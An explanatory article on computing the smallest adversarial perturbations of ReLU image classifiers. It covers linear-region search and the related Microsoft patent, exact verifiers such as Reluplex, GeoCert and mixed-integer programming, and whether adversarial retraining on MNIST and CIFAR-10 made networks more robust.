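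s = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.4 = 2x₁ − 1.4.

The second pixel cancels out. The score reaches zero at x₁ = 0.7, so the nearest boundary point is 0.3 away. The solver can return (0.7, 0.5), or any other point with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, because the L∞ distance counts only the larger of the two changes.

The exact problem is also easy to solve here because there are only four combinations of active units. The table gives the score s in each region and the L∞ distance from (1, 0.5) to the nearest point of that region where s ≤ 0.

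| Active units | Score s | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2x₁ − 1.4 | 0.3 |
| h₁ only | x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 | 0.3 |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ − 1.4 | 0.3 |
| neither | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The true distance is therefore 0.3, and searching one region was enough to find it. It was enough because both ReLUs add to the score and a ReLU's output is never less than its input, so s is at least 2x₁ − 1.4 everywhere and can't reach zero while x₁ is above 0.7. A real network also has ReLUs that subtract from the score, so its nearest adversarial example may lie in another region.

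The region's boundaries can change which point the search returns even when they do not change its distance from the image. Take the image (1, 0.9), which has the same pattern of active units and the same score of 0.6. The gradient of s is (2, 0), so a step of 0.3 by the fast gradient sign method changes only the first pixel and ends at (0.7, 0.9). There x₁ is below x₂, so h₁ is off, the score is 0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the label has not changed. The linear program includes the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂, so it must lower the second pixel as well. It returns a point with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ between 0.6 and 0.7, where s is zero and the distance is still 0.3. Bastani and colleagues remark that the nearest adversarial example need not lie in the direction of the signed gradient, and in this example the boundary at x₁ = x₂ is the reason.

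### Adding only the constraints that fail

According to the patent application, the linear program for a real classifier can have several hundred thousand constraints and take a commercial solver minutes to solve. Most of the constraints have no effect on the answer, just as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 had no effect on the distance above, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

Bastani and colleagues therefore solved the problem in rounds. They began with the equations alone and left out the inequalities. They then checked the answer against the full list, added the constraints that it violated, and solved again, until the answer violated none. For the image (1, 0.9), the rounds could go as follows, with the distance as the quantity to minimise throughout:

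1. The equations are h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4. The nearest point that satisfies them is the image itself, at distance 0. It violates the condition that the other label must win.
2. With s ≤ 0 added, the nearest points have x₁ = 0.7. The solver may leave the second pixel alone and return (0.7, 0.9), which violates x₁ ≥ x₂.
3. With x₁ ≥ x₂ added, the solver returns a point such as (0.7, 0.65). It satisfies every constraint, so the process stops.

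The method never added the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 to the program. Its answer in round 2 is the same as one step of DeepFool in the L∞ norm for the same target label, since 0.6 divided by the L1 norm of the gradient is 0.3. For a two-class network, the method therefore takes a tangent step and then makes any corrections needed to keep the image in the region, whereas DeepFool would compute a new tangent at the new point.

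Solving in rounds is as accurate as solving the full program at once. Leaving out constraints can only enlarge the set of candidates, so the shortest distance in a partial program is never greater than in the full one. If the point at that distance also satisfies the constraints left out, no point in the full program can be nearer. At worst, the process adds every constraint and solves the full program.

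Giving the solver the constraints in rounds instead of all at once cut the search time on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, from more than two minutes per image to about 1.5 seconds. Bastani and colleagues describe the gain as an order of magnitude, but these times imply that the search was at least 80 times faster. Without the rounds, attacking the 60,000 MNIST training images one at a time would take at least 83 days. According to the patent application, two or three rounds are usually enough, and each round may add a batch of, for example, a thousand violated constraints.

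The time still grows with the network. For Network in Network, a 23-layer classifier of CIFAR-10 images, one search took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. At that rate, one pass over the 50,000 training images would take six to nine days. But each image has its own linear program, so the work is easy to divide among many machines.

### Why the estimate never understates the distance

The image that the linear program returns is a real adversarial example, apart from the exact tie at the boundary. Inside the region, the constraints reproduce the network's calculation without any approximation, so the network's scores for that image are the ones the solver computed. The distance ρ̂ that the search reports is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, as with any successful attack:

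ρ̂ ≥ ρ.

The estimate is too large whenever the nearest adversarial example lies outside the region or has a label other than the second-ranked one. If no point in the region has the second-ranked label, the linear program has no solution and the search finds no adversarial example for that image.

Unlike the L-BFGS attack, the linear program guarantees that no other image in the region that gets the target label is closer to the original than the one it finds. The guarantee covers only a small part of the input space, so it can't certify that a classifier is safe at a given perturbation budget.

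The overestimate affects the two statistics that Bastani and colleagues used to describe a whole classifier. One of these, adversarial frequency, is the share of images with ρ ≤ ε, where ε is 20 grey levels. If ρ̂ is too large, some images with a nearby adversarial example are not counted, so the measured frequency is at most the true one. Apart from sampling error, a classifier may therefore look more robust than it is, but never less.

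Adversarial severity is the average ρ among the images that count towards the frequency, and a smaller average means a more severe problem. Errors in the search can raise or lower this average. Suppose two images have true distances of 5 and 19 grey levels, with an average of 12. If the search returns 8 and 20, the average rises to 14. If it returns 6 and 21, the second image no longer counts and the average falls to 6. The frequency is therefore easier to interpret than the severity, and Bastani and colleagues also consider it usually more important.

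### From a solution to a training image

The linear program's solution is not yet a usable training image, because it lies exactly on the boundary, where two scores are equal, and its pixels can have fractional values. Saving it as an image rounds each value to a whole grey level, a shift of up to half a level. Bastani and colleagues found that this rounding often restored the original label.

For retraining, they therefore required the wrong label to win by a margin:

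score of ℓ ≥ score of j + 3 for every other class j

After softmax, a lead of 3 makes the wrong label at least e³ (about 20) times as probable as any other. The constraint is still linear, so the method does not change, but the image has to move further. In the network with two pixels, requiring s ≤ −0.2 instead of s ≤ 0 moves the target from x₁ = 0.7 to x₁ = 0.6 and increases the distance from 0.3 to 0.4. The images used in retraining are somewhat further from the originals than the nearest boundary point in the region.

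### What the patent covers

Five of the paper's six authors filed the patent application on 28 April 2016. It appeared as US 2017/0316281 on 2 November 2017, and the United States granted it as patent 10,007,866 on 26 June 2018. A commercial database entry for *Neural network image classifier* by Criminisi, Nori and colleagues (2018) lists Microsoft Technology Licensing, LLC as applicant and current owner. A library's copy of the European Patent Office record, under the names of Nori, Bastani and colleagues, gives the same grant date but no owner.

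A patent's independent claims set out what it protects, and its dependent claims add details to them. The broadest claim of the 2017 application describes a "training engine" with access to a trained image classifier. For each of many training images, the engine searches a surrounding region in which the network is linear, finds an image that the network misclassifies, and then trains the network further on the images found. The dependent claims add the parts of the algorithm one by one:

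- The region is a convex polyhedron, and the search looks for the closest adversarial example in it.
- The engine runs the training image through the network and builds the constraint system from the network's response.
- It removes the either-or constraints and solves the resulting linear program.
- It starts from the equations, adds the inequalities that the current answer violates, and finishes in fewer than five rounds.
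- It computes many adversarial images in parallel.

The granted version, *Neural network image classifier* (2018), is narrower than the application, which also claimed generating adversarial images by solving a constraint system, with no further training. In the grant, every independent claim includes both searching a linear region and training further on the results. Each also specifies either that the constraint system comes from the network's response to the training image or that the region is a convex polyhedron. Removing the either-or constraints and solving in rounds remain in dependent claims, so a system could fall under the main claim without doing either.

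The patent uses "linear" more loosely than the paper does. Its description calls a network linear where a linear relationship describes the network's response well, and its main claim refers to a constraint system "approximating" the region, although a ReLU network requires no approximation. The broader wording may be meant to cover networks whose units are only roughly linear, but the description works out the constraints only for fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers.

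According to the description, the engine stops repeating the rounds of attack and further training when it finds fewer adversarial examples than a set number, or when their average distance from the training images exceeds a set value. Both tests use the engine's own search, so they can show only that adversarial examples have become rarer or more distant within the regions it searches.

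## What does the search of a single linear region miss?

If the nearest adversarial example lies just beyond the edge of the image's linear region, the search cannot find it. A network with a single input is enough to show this:

s(x) = ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(0.8 − x) − 0.2

The label again depends on the sign of s, and the image is x = 1. The first ReLU is active there and the second is not, so the image's linear region is x ≥ 0.8, where s = x − 0.2. The lowest score in that region is 0.6, at x = 0.8, so every point in it has the same label and the search finds no adversarial example.

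Below x = 0.8, the second ReLU switches on and the score becomes 5x − 3.4, which reaches zero at x = 0.68. The true distance is therefore 0.32.

Extending the region's formula past its edge does not help much. The line x − 0.2 reaches zero at x = 0.2, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.8, two and a half times the true distance. DeepFool would jump to that point, find that the label had changed, and stop. FGSM with a budget of 0.4 would find a closer adversarial example. It uses only the direction of the slope, which is the same on both sides of the bend, and it lands at x = 0.6, where s = −0.4.

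### Do an image and its adversarial version share a region?

To test this, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur computed exactly where the straight line between an image and its FGSM version passes from one linear region to the next in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Along a line, the input of each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, and a simple division gives the crossing point. These points cut the line into pieces. Within each piece, the next layer's inputs also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation can be repeated layer by layer. For the line from 1 to 0.6 in the example, this method gives two pieces that meet at 0.8.

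On three CIFAR-10 networks, the line from a black image to a test image had on average between about 2,600 and 14,000 pieces. The lines to FGSM images are much shorter, but they also crossed many regions. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur divided the number of pieces by the length of the line, then did the same for a random change of the same size and compared the two. In one of the two sets of results, the median ratio for ordinarily trained networks was 1.36, so the attack direction typically crossed about a third more regions than the random one. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the attack direction crossed fewer regions for at least a quarter of the images.

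This rules out a strict version of the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that it falsifies the explanation's fundamental assumption, but the explanation doesn't require the two to share a region. As they conceded, a network can still behave almost linearly across hundreds of regions if the slope changes little from one to the next.

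They therefore ran a second test, comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient in every later piece of the line. The average error, weighted by the length of the pieces, was over 250%. This is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the tangent is a poor predictor of how much the network's output changes. It is less informative about whether the tangent points the right way. In the one-input example, half of FGSM's step of 0.4 lies where the slope is 1 and half where it is 5. The average error relative to the slope at the image is 200%, yet the attack works. Counting how many of the gradient's signs stay the same along the step would be a fairer test of FGSM.

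A linear program that searches only the original image's region cannot return the FGSM image if it lies in another region, however good the gradient direction is. The test still doesn't show how often the single-region search fails, because FGSM takes the largest step allowed and a nearer adversarial example may exist inside the region.

Networks trained for robustness, either on PGD attacks or with DiffAI, a method that bounds the network's output over a whole neighbourhood, had up to five times fewer linear pieces than networks with standard training for the same change to the image. But their adversarial examples also tend to be further from the original image, so a single-region search does not necessarily miss fewer of them.

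### Sampling regions near the boundary

One remedy is to solve the same kind of problem in many regions. Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack a year later, developed such a search with Jonas Rauber. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, begin at the decision boundary instead of at the image:

1. Pick a wrong class that the network scores highly, and find the nearest training image that the network correctly puts in that class.
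2. Halve the line between the two images repeatedly until the point where the label changes is known precisely.
3. Choose a random point close to the best adversarial image so far, usually on the side facing the original.
4. Find that point's linear region, and look for the adversarial image in it that is closest to the original.
5. Keep the result if it is closer than the best so far, and return to step 3.

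The search checks 400 or 500 regions in this way and then starts again from another class. It relies on the boundary continuing from one region into its neighbours, so a point on the boundary probably has a better one nearby. In the one-input example, any sample between 0 and 0.8 gives the exact answer of 0.68. On a traffic-sign network, checking about 15 regions gave distances close to the final ones.

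Croce and colleagues used the L2 norm, which makes step 4 a quadratic program. Their earlier version could only handle networks of up to about 10,000 units, because its commercial solver had to hold every constraint in memory. The new solver avoids this by using forward and backward passes through the network to multiply by the constraint matrix, without storing it. It also stops searching a region once it can prove that the region contains no image better than the best found so far. The new solver made the search about a thousand times faster, and the largest network they attacked had 2.9 million units.

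The most striking result came from an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks. The table shows its robust accuracy on 500 test images when the attacker has an L2 budget instead. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a successor to the 2013 L-BFGS attack and also searches for the smallest change.

| L2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD, 10,000 starts | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
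| 1.0 | 94.8% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

At a budget of 2.0, the strongest of the usual attacks failed on more than half the images, even though the network was robust on at most 3.2% of the images. This looks like gradient masking.

Such large gaps were not typical. On the CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison, the region search was at best slightly stronger than the best competing attack and at worst 1.4 percentage points weaker, and Carlini–Wagner did a little better than it on average. The region search was also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini–Wagner took 55 hours for all 500, and DeepFool took less than a minute. The region search was mainly useful as a safeguard against overestimating robustness,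 because its robust accuracy was never more than five points above the lowest figure from any attack in the main comparison. Every other attack, including PGD with 10,000 starts, was at least 50 points above that lowest figure in some case.

### Working outwards from the image

Searching a random sample of regions can also miss the nearest adversarial example. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which visits regions in order of their distance from the image instead of sampling them at random.

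GeoCert relies on the regions tiling the input space without gaps, with neighbours sharing a whole wall rather than part of one. Crossing a wall normally switches exactly one ReLU. The algorithm computes the distance from the image to every wall of its region and puts the walls in a queue, nearest first. If the first wall in the queue is part of the decision boundary, the search ends. If it is a border between two regions, the algorithm removes it from the queue, adds the walls of the region behind it, and continues.

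In the one-input example, the first wall is at x = 0.8, a distance of 0.2 from the image. It is only a border between regions, so the algorithm enters the next region and finds the decision boundary at a distance of 0.32 and another border at a distance of 1. The decision boundary is now first in the queue. No part of it can be nearer, because any path from the image to a nearer boundary point would have to cross a nearer wall, and the algorithm would have taken that wall first.

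The distance to the wall at the head of the queue is also a lower bound on ρ at every stage, so GeoCert, unlike an attack, gives a guarantee even if it stops early. Jordan and colleagues improved the early bounds by using a limit on how fast the scores can change. If the correct class leads by a wide margin at some wall, the boundary must be well beyond it, and the search can leave that wall until later.

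The drawback is that the plain version of GeoCert must visit every region that comes closer to the image than the nearest adversarial example does. Jordan and colleagues tested networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. GeoCert took 1.3 seconds per image on a network with 70 ReLUs and 4.0 seconds on one with 40, though the average L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example was similar (0.191 and 0.187). The number of ReLUs alone therefore does not determine the time. On a network with 60 ReLUs in three layers, GeoCert did not finish within five minutes per image.

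These networks are tiny, but GeoCert can compute the exact size of the smallest change that fools them, so we can measure how much an ordinary attack overestimates it. The smallest L2 changes GeoCert found were on average 31.6% shorter than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Keeping the either-or: Reluplex

Other exact methods keep both alternatives for every ReLU, whereas the single-region search keeps only one. They try to avoid checking all the combinations, and they do not move through regions one at a time.

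*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with values that violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input z and output a as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate a = max(0, z).

Take the one-input example and ask whether any x between 0.6 and 1 has s ≤ 0. The first ReLU is always active there, so only the second matters, with z = 0.8 − x and s = x − 4a − 0.2. The solver might proceed like this:

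- It starts at the image, with x = 1, z = −0.2 and a = 0. The score is 0.8, which is too high.
- It raises a to 0.2, which brings the score down to 0. But the ReLU is now broken, because an input of −0.2 cannot produce an output of 0.2.
- It repairs the ReLU by raising z to 0.2, which moves x to 0.6. The score is −0.4 and every constraint holds, so x = 0.6 is an adversarial example.

The solver handled the second ReLU without fixing it in advance as on or off. When repairs keep failing, it has to split the problem into an active case and an inactive one. Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs of a ReLU before splitting on it. Each split tightens the limits on the other units, and they often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, likewise notes that in many cases the algorithm needs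 no splits.

If the solver finds no solution, no adversarial example exists within the budget. A researcher can find the nearest adversarial example by reducing the budget until the solver no longer finds a solution. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to construct provably nearest adversarial examples, and used these to check a network trained on attacked images. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this work the first serious calculation of exact robustness, but adds that the solver makes it slow and unsuitable for large networks.

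The tests in the Reluplex paper support this. They used 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, far fewer than an MNIST digit has. Proving one safety property for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours in total, and the solver timed out on the other four. Even so, these networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier exact methods had handled.

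### Keeping the either-or: mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote each either-or as a switch d that must be 0 or 1. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can only lie between l and u for the changes the attacker may make, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

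a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d is 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second then requires z to be zero or negative. If d is 1, the second and fourth force a to equal z, and the first requires z to be zero or positive. The result is a linear program except for the switches, and commercial solvers for problems of this kind are highly developed. They first solve a convex relaxation, in which each switch can take any value between 0 and 1. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the exact problem. Otherwise the solver fixes a switch at 0, then at 1, and examines the two smaller problems.

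Most ReLUs do not need a switch. In the one-input example, a budget of 0.1 keeps x between 0.9 and 1.1, so the second ReLU's input is always negative and the unit stays off. With a budget of 0.4, its input can have either sign, so it needs a switch. If no unit in a network needs one, every change the budget allows stays inside the image's linear region, and the single-region search, run for every wrong label, is exact at that budget.

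Tjeng and colleagues computed rough limits for every unit first, then computed tighter ones only where the sign was still in doubt. One of their MNIST networks had 48,064 ReLUs, of which on average only 312 could switch within a budget of 0.1. The number of doubtful units affects running time more than the size of the network does. Two MNIST networks of identical design had 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained with a convex relaxation had 121 doubtful units on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. The one trained on PGD attacks had 546 and took 136 seconds.

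On small networks, this method found nearest adversarial examples a hundred to a thousand times faster than Reluplex. The largest network it handled had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the network labelled only 27% of unaltered test images correctly, and an image that is already misclassified needs no search. The network had also been trained with a convex relaxation, as had most of the others in the study.

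For several MNIST networks, the solver reached a definite answer on all 10,000 test images, so the robust accuracy is exact rather than an upper bound. The next table compares this exact accuracy with the PGD estimate for four networks. All four have the 4,804-ReLU design, and each was trained for the budget shown.

| L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
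|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly exact at the smallest budget and almost ten points too high at the largest. PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example was only just within the budget. This makes sense, because such images have only a small region of adversarial examples within the budget. PGD can therefore give a robust accuracy close to the truth even when it estimates ρ poorly for individual images.

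None of these comparisons includes the single-region search of Bastani and colleagues, so they do not measure its error. But they show that even attacks that can cross regions can considerably overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A search confined to one region can also miss that example if it lies in another region.

### How researchers estimate the distance now

Exact methods are still infeasible for most RobustBench classifiers, so researchers combine several attacks and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) built such ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change instead of working within a fixed budget. One of the seven is their own adaptation of AutoAttack's version of PGD. It shrinks the budget when the attack succeeds and enlarges it when the attack fails,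 so the search closes in on the boundary.

The shortest distance for each image gives a curve of robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. To choose the ensemble, Scionis and colleagues measured how far each attack lowers this curve on 17 classifiers. At each step, they gave more computing time to the attack that lowered the average curve most relative to the extra computation. The three resulting ensembles use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

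Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 other classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each, and compared them with AutoAttack. The ensembles did better with L2 budgets than with L∞ budgets. At the usual L2 budget, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers and lowered the measured robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet model, it lowered the figure from 20.3% to 15.5%. With an L∞ budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. Over the whole L∞ curve, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13, but AutoAttack doesn't report distances, so its curve had to be reconstructed from runs at ten budgets.

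The curves matter because the ranking of classifiers depends on the budget. Under AutoAttack with L2 changes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied, which can't be seen on a leaderboard that uses only one budget.

The distances are still upper bounds. Scionis and colleagues score an ensemble by how close it comes to the best result of the whole pool, so a score near 100% does not mean that the distances are near the true ones. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, and they warn that the pool cannot faithfully evaluate a defence that masks gradients. The pool contains no search over linear regions and no gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square Attack, although they suggest adding gradient-free attacks.

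To save time, they also propose that a developer reject a new classifier if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, since further attacks can only lower the new classifier's curve. But the established classifier's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it. The rejection is safe only while the 12,000-pass ensemble remains the standard for both.

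## What did retraining on the images found by region search achieve?

Region search misses many adversarial examples, but the ones it returns are real, so a network can learn from them. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues retrained two classifiers on these examples. The digit classifier became moderately more robust, but the classifier of small colour images remained almost as easy to fool. They also retrained the digit classifier on images from the older L-BFGS attack. That network appeared the most robust when tested with L-BFGS, but region search fooled it nearly as often as it fooled the original network.

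### Frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues judged the retrained networks by adversarial frequency, P(ρ ≤ ε), and adversarial severity, the average E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε], again with ε set to 20 grey levels. Higher frequency and lower severity are both worse.

The frequency has lasted better. Tjeng and colleagues credit the 2016 paper with its counterpart, which most researchers now call robust accuracy.

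A conference reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues noticed that the severity measure can get worse when a network improves. Suppose ε is 20 and three images have distances of 4, 10 and 19, so the severity is their average, 11. If retraining moves the third to 21 and leaves the others alone, the severity drops to 7 because it averages only the distances within ε, although no image has become easier to attack. The reviewer suggested averaging over all images and counting those beyond ε as zero, but in this example that average falls further, from 11 to 4.7. Counting them as ε would work, because the average then rises to 11.3. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a later short version of the paper, reported only the frequency.

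### Two rounds of retraining on handwritten digits

The digit classifier was LeNet, with ReLUs in place of its sigmoid units. Bastani and colleagues retrained it for up to two rounds on region-search images and, separately, on L-BFGS images, then used the test digits to run both attacks against every network. Both attacks targeted the label with the second-highest score.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by region search | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by region search |
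|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS images, one round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS images, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Region-search images, one round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Region-search images, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On the original network, region search found adversarial examples for 715 of the 10,000 test digits, and L-BFGS found them for 132. Both methods can only undercount the digits that have adversarial examples, so the higher figure is closer to the true number.

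Which retrained network looks best depends on the attack used to measure it. Two rounds of retraining on L-BFGS images cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by only 2.5%, or 18 digits, when measured with region search. Two rounds on region-search images cut it by 30% according to region search and by 15% according to L-BFGS. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the L-BFGS network had overfitted to the attack that made its training images. Several earlier studies had tested a retrained network only with the attack used to retrain it, which in this case would have led to choosing the wrong network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned the year before that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness.

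One of the reviewers applied this criticism to Bastani and colleagues, who had also measured their main improvement with their own search. The L-BFGS column has the only test of their network with an attack not used in its training, and the gain there is 20 digits in 10,000. That is weak evidence, especially with only one set of results per network.

The comparison also changed more than the search algorithm. To guard against rounding, Bastani and colleagues required the wrong label's score to lead by 3 in region search but only by 0.15 in L-BFGS. A lead of 3 makes the wrong label 20 times as probable as any other, while a lead of 0.15 makes it 1.16 times as probable. They chose the smaller margin because L-BFGS found far fewer images with a larger one. Even so, rounding undid 8.3% of the adversarial images on the training set. The region-search network was therefore trained on images further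 inside the wrong class, and probably on more of them. Either difference could explain part of its advantage.

The choice of norm may also have put L-BFGS at a disadvantage. The original attack penalised the Euclidean length of the change, whereas the frequency depends on L∞ distance. Bastani and colleagues describe the attack with an L∞ penalty, but they ran it with another group's tool, and a reviewer complained that they had not checked whether the tool reproduced the original attack.

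Clean accuracy rose slightly in all four retrained networks. The largest gain, from 99.08% to 99.23%, amounts to 15 more digits classified correctly. Extra training alone might have produced some of the improvement, and the table doesn't include a network trained longer on only ordinary digits for comparison.

### Why did FGSM find almost nothing?

With a step of 20 grey levels, FGSM fooled the original LeNet on one of the 10,000 test digits and four of the 60,000 training digits, so Bastani and colleagues left FGSM out of the table.

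This is odd because, for 715 test digits, region search reached a boundary within 20 levels without leaving the linear region. A tangent step isn't confined to that region, so in theory it needs at most the same distance. If LeNet had stayed close to linear over the whole step, FGSM should have fooled it on most of those digits.

The network's output may bend sharply within 20 levels, which would make an attack that follows one tangent work poorly. Or there may have been a problem with the gradients, such as the rounding to zero that Croce and Hein later found in other networks. Bastani and colleagues gave no explanation, so the result is weak evidence about FGSM in general.

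### One round on CIFAR-10

The colour-picture classifier was Network in Network, and Bastani and colleagues retrained it for a single round:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.31% | 61.5% | 2.82 |
| Region-search images, one round | 90.35% | 59.6% | 3.88 |

Retraining hardly changed the frequency. It improved the severity by about one grey level, and the statistic is fairly trustworthy here because few pictures dropped out of the count. Even if all of those had been at distance zero, removing them would have raised the average only to 2.91. The adversarial examples that region search could find were therefore farther from the original pictures than before, though still less than four grey levels away on average.

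A reviewer asked why the method did so little for this network. A possible reason, judging by the distances, is that region search looks for the nearest adversarial example. Most of the pictures added to the training set were therefore probably only a few levels from the originals and contained little information about changes of 10 or 20 levels. After retraining, the network withstood slightly larger changes, but very few pictures crossed the 20-level threshold. This fits Bastani and colleagues' remark that the improvement was clearest at small distances. On MNIST the average distance was already about 12 levels, so a modest increase could move many more digits past 20.

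The true frequency before retraining was probably much higher than 61.5%. It is hard to believe that the other 38.5% of the pictures could withstand changes of 20 levels when changes of fewer than three were enough for the rest. More likely, region search found no picture with the second-ranked label inside many of those linear regions. If 61.5% was an undercount, the drop of 1.9 points could be due to the search as easily as to the network.

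The retrained network also made about 11% more errors on ordinary pictures. The 2016 paper describes its accuracy as similar to the original's, while the later short version describes it as "also reduced". Bastani and colleagues did not retrain this network on L-BFGS images, so the evidence for overfitting to an attack comes only from the experiments on digits.

### The patent's transfer table

The patent application, *Neural Network Image Classifier*, contains a different comparison. It gives the accuracy of retrained networks on two sets of adversarial images, one from region search and the other from an unnamed attack that follows the gradient of a loss function.

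| Images used in retraining | Accuracy on the loss-gradient images | Accuracy on the region-search images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss-gradient attack, one round | 59.1% | 3.51% |
| Loss-gradient attack, two rounds | 63.1% | 3.5% |
| Region search, one round | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| Region search, probably two rounds | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The application labels both of the last two rows "one round", but its text mentions one or two rounds for each method, so the final row is presumably the second round.

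These results show overfitting much more clearly than the frequencies on LeNet do. Retraining on the loss-gradient images more than doubled accuracy on images of that kind, but the network still misclassified 96.5% of the region-search images. Networks retrained on the region-search images did better on the loss-gradient images than networks retrained on those images themselves.

But the table almost certainly reports accuracy on old images, made by attacking the original network. A fresh attack on each retrained network would have produced images that fool it, so accuracy on them would have been close to zero in every row. A figure of 71.7% therefore means that the network learned to label most of the old images correctly, not that region search now fails on 71.7% of images. On LeNet, a fresh search after two rounds still fooled the network on 503 test digits, 70% as many as before.

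The application goes further and says that the retrained classifier generalises well to adversarial examples it has not trained on. Its evidence is a test on images from one other attack, which uses the loss gradient, and the original network already labelled 28% of those images correctly. The application does not name the network or the dataset, or say whether the test images were separate from the training images. If the margins were the same as in the paper, the loss-gradient images were easier to classify, since they lay only just inside the wrong class. The table supports the narrower claim that retraining on region-search images also helped with images from the weaker attack. The second round raised accuracy on region-search images by 4.3 percentage points and lowered it on loss-gradient images by 0.8, so the extra round did not obviously broaden the protection.

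### When a network only looks more robust

If an attack finds fewer adversarial examples after retraining, they may have become rarer, or the attack may have become worse at finding them.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) shows that training can produce the second outcome on purpose. It is a collection of networks for testing verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network has no adversarial example within a budget. Each network is trained to give a wrong label to certain altered inputs chosen in advance, and to resist every adversarial example that ordinary attacks can find. If the training succeeds, these attacks find nothing, although the planted examples are still there. The wrong label must beat the correct one by only a small margin at these points, because a large margin made them easier for attacks to find.

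Ordinary retraining also corrects only the images that its attack finds, although it does not plant anything. In the *SoundnessBench* training, learning from new attacked inputs often broke the network's resistance to older ones, so the training had to keep several recent sets in use. Retraining in rounds could have the same problem.

### Checking the true distance with an exact solver

An exact solver can distinguish the two outcomes, but only on very small networks. Carlini and colleagues used one to test the multi-step adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy.

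They picked ten test digits and searched for the nearest image that the network gave each of the nine wrong labels, for 90 searches per network. Each search started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and used Reluplex to look for closer ones until the smallest distance was known to within 0.001.

Reluplex finished 35 of the searches on both networks. For these, adversarial training more than quadrupled the average L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example, from 0.039 to 0.165, or from about 10 grey levels to 42. No future attack can find closer examples for those digits and labels on the adversarially trained network. The Carlini–Wagner attack had estimated the distances at 0.042 and 0.18. Its average error was about the same on both networks, so there was no sign that training had merely made the attack less effective.

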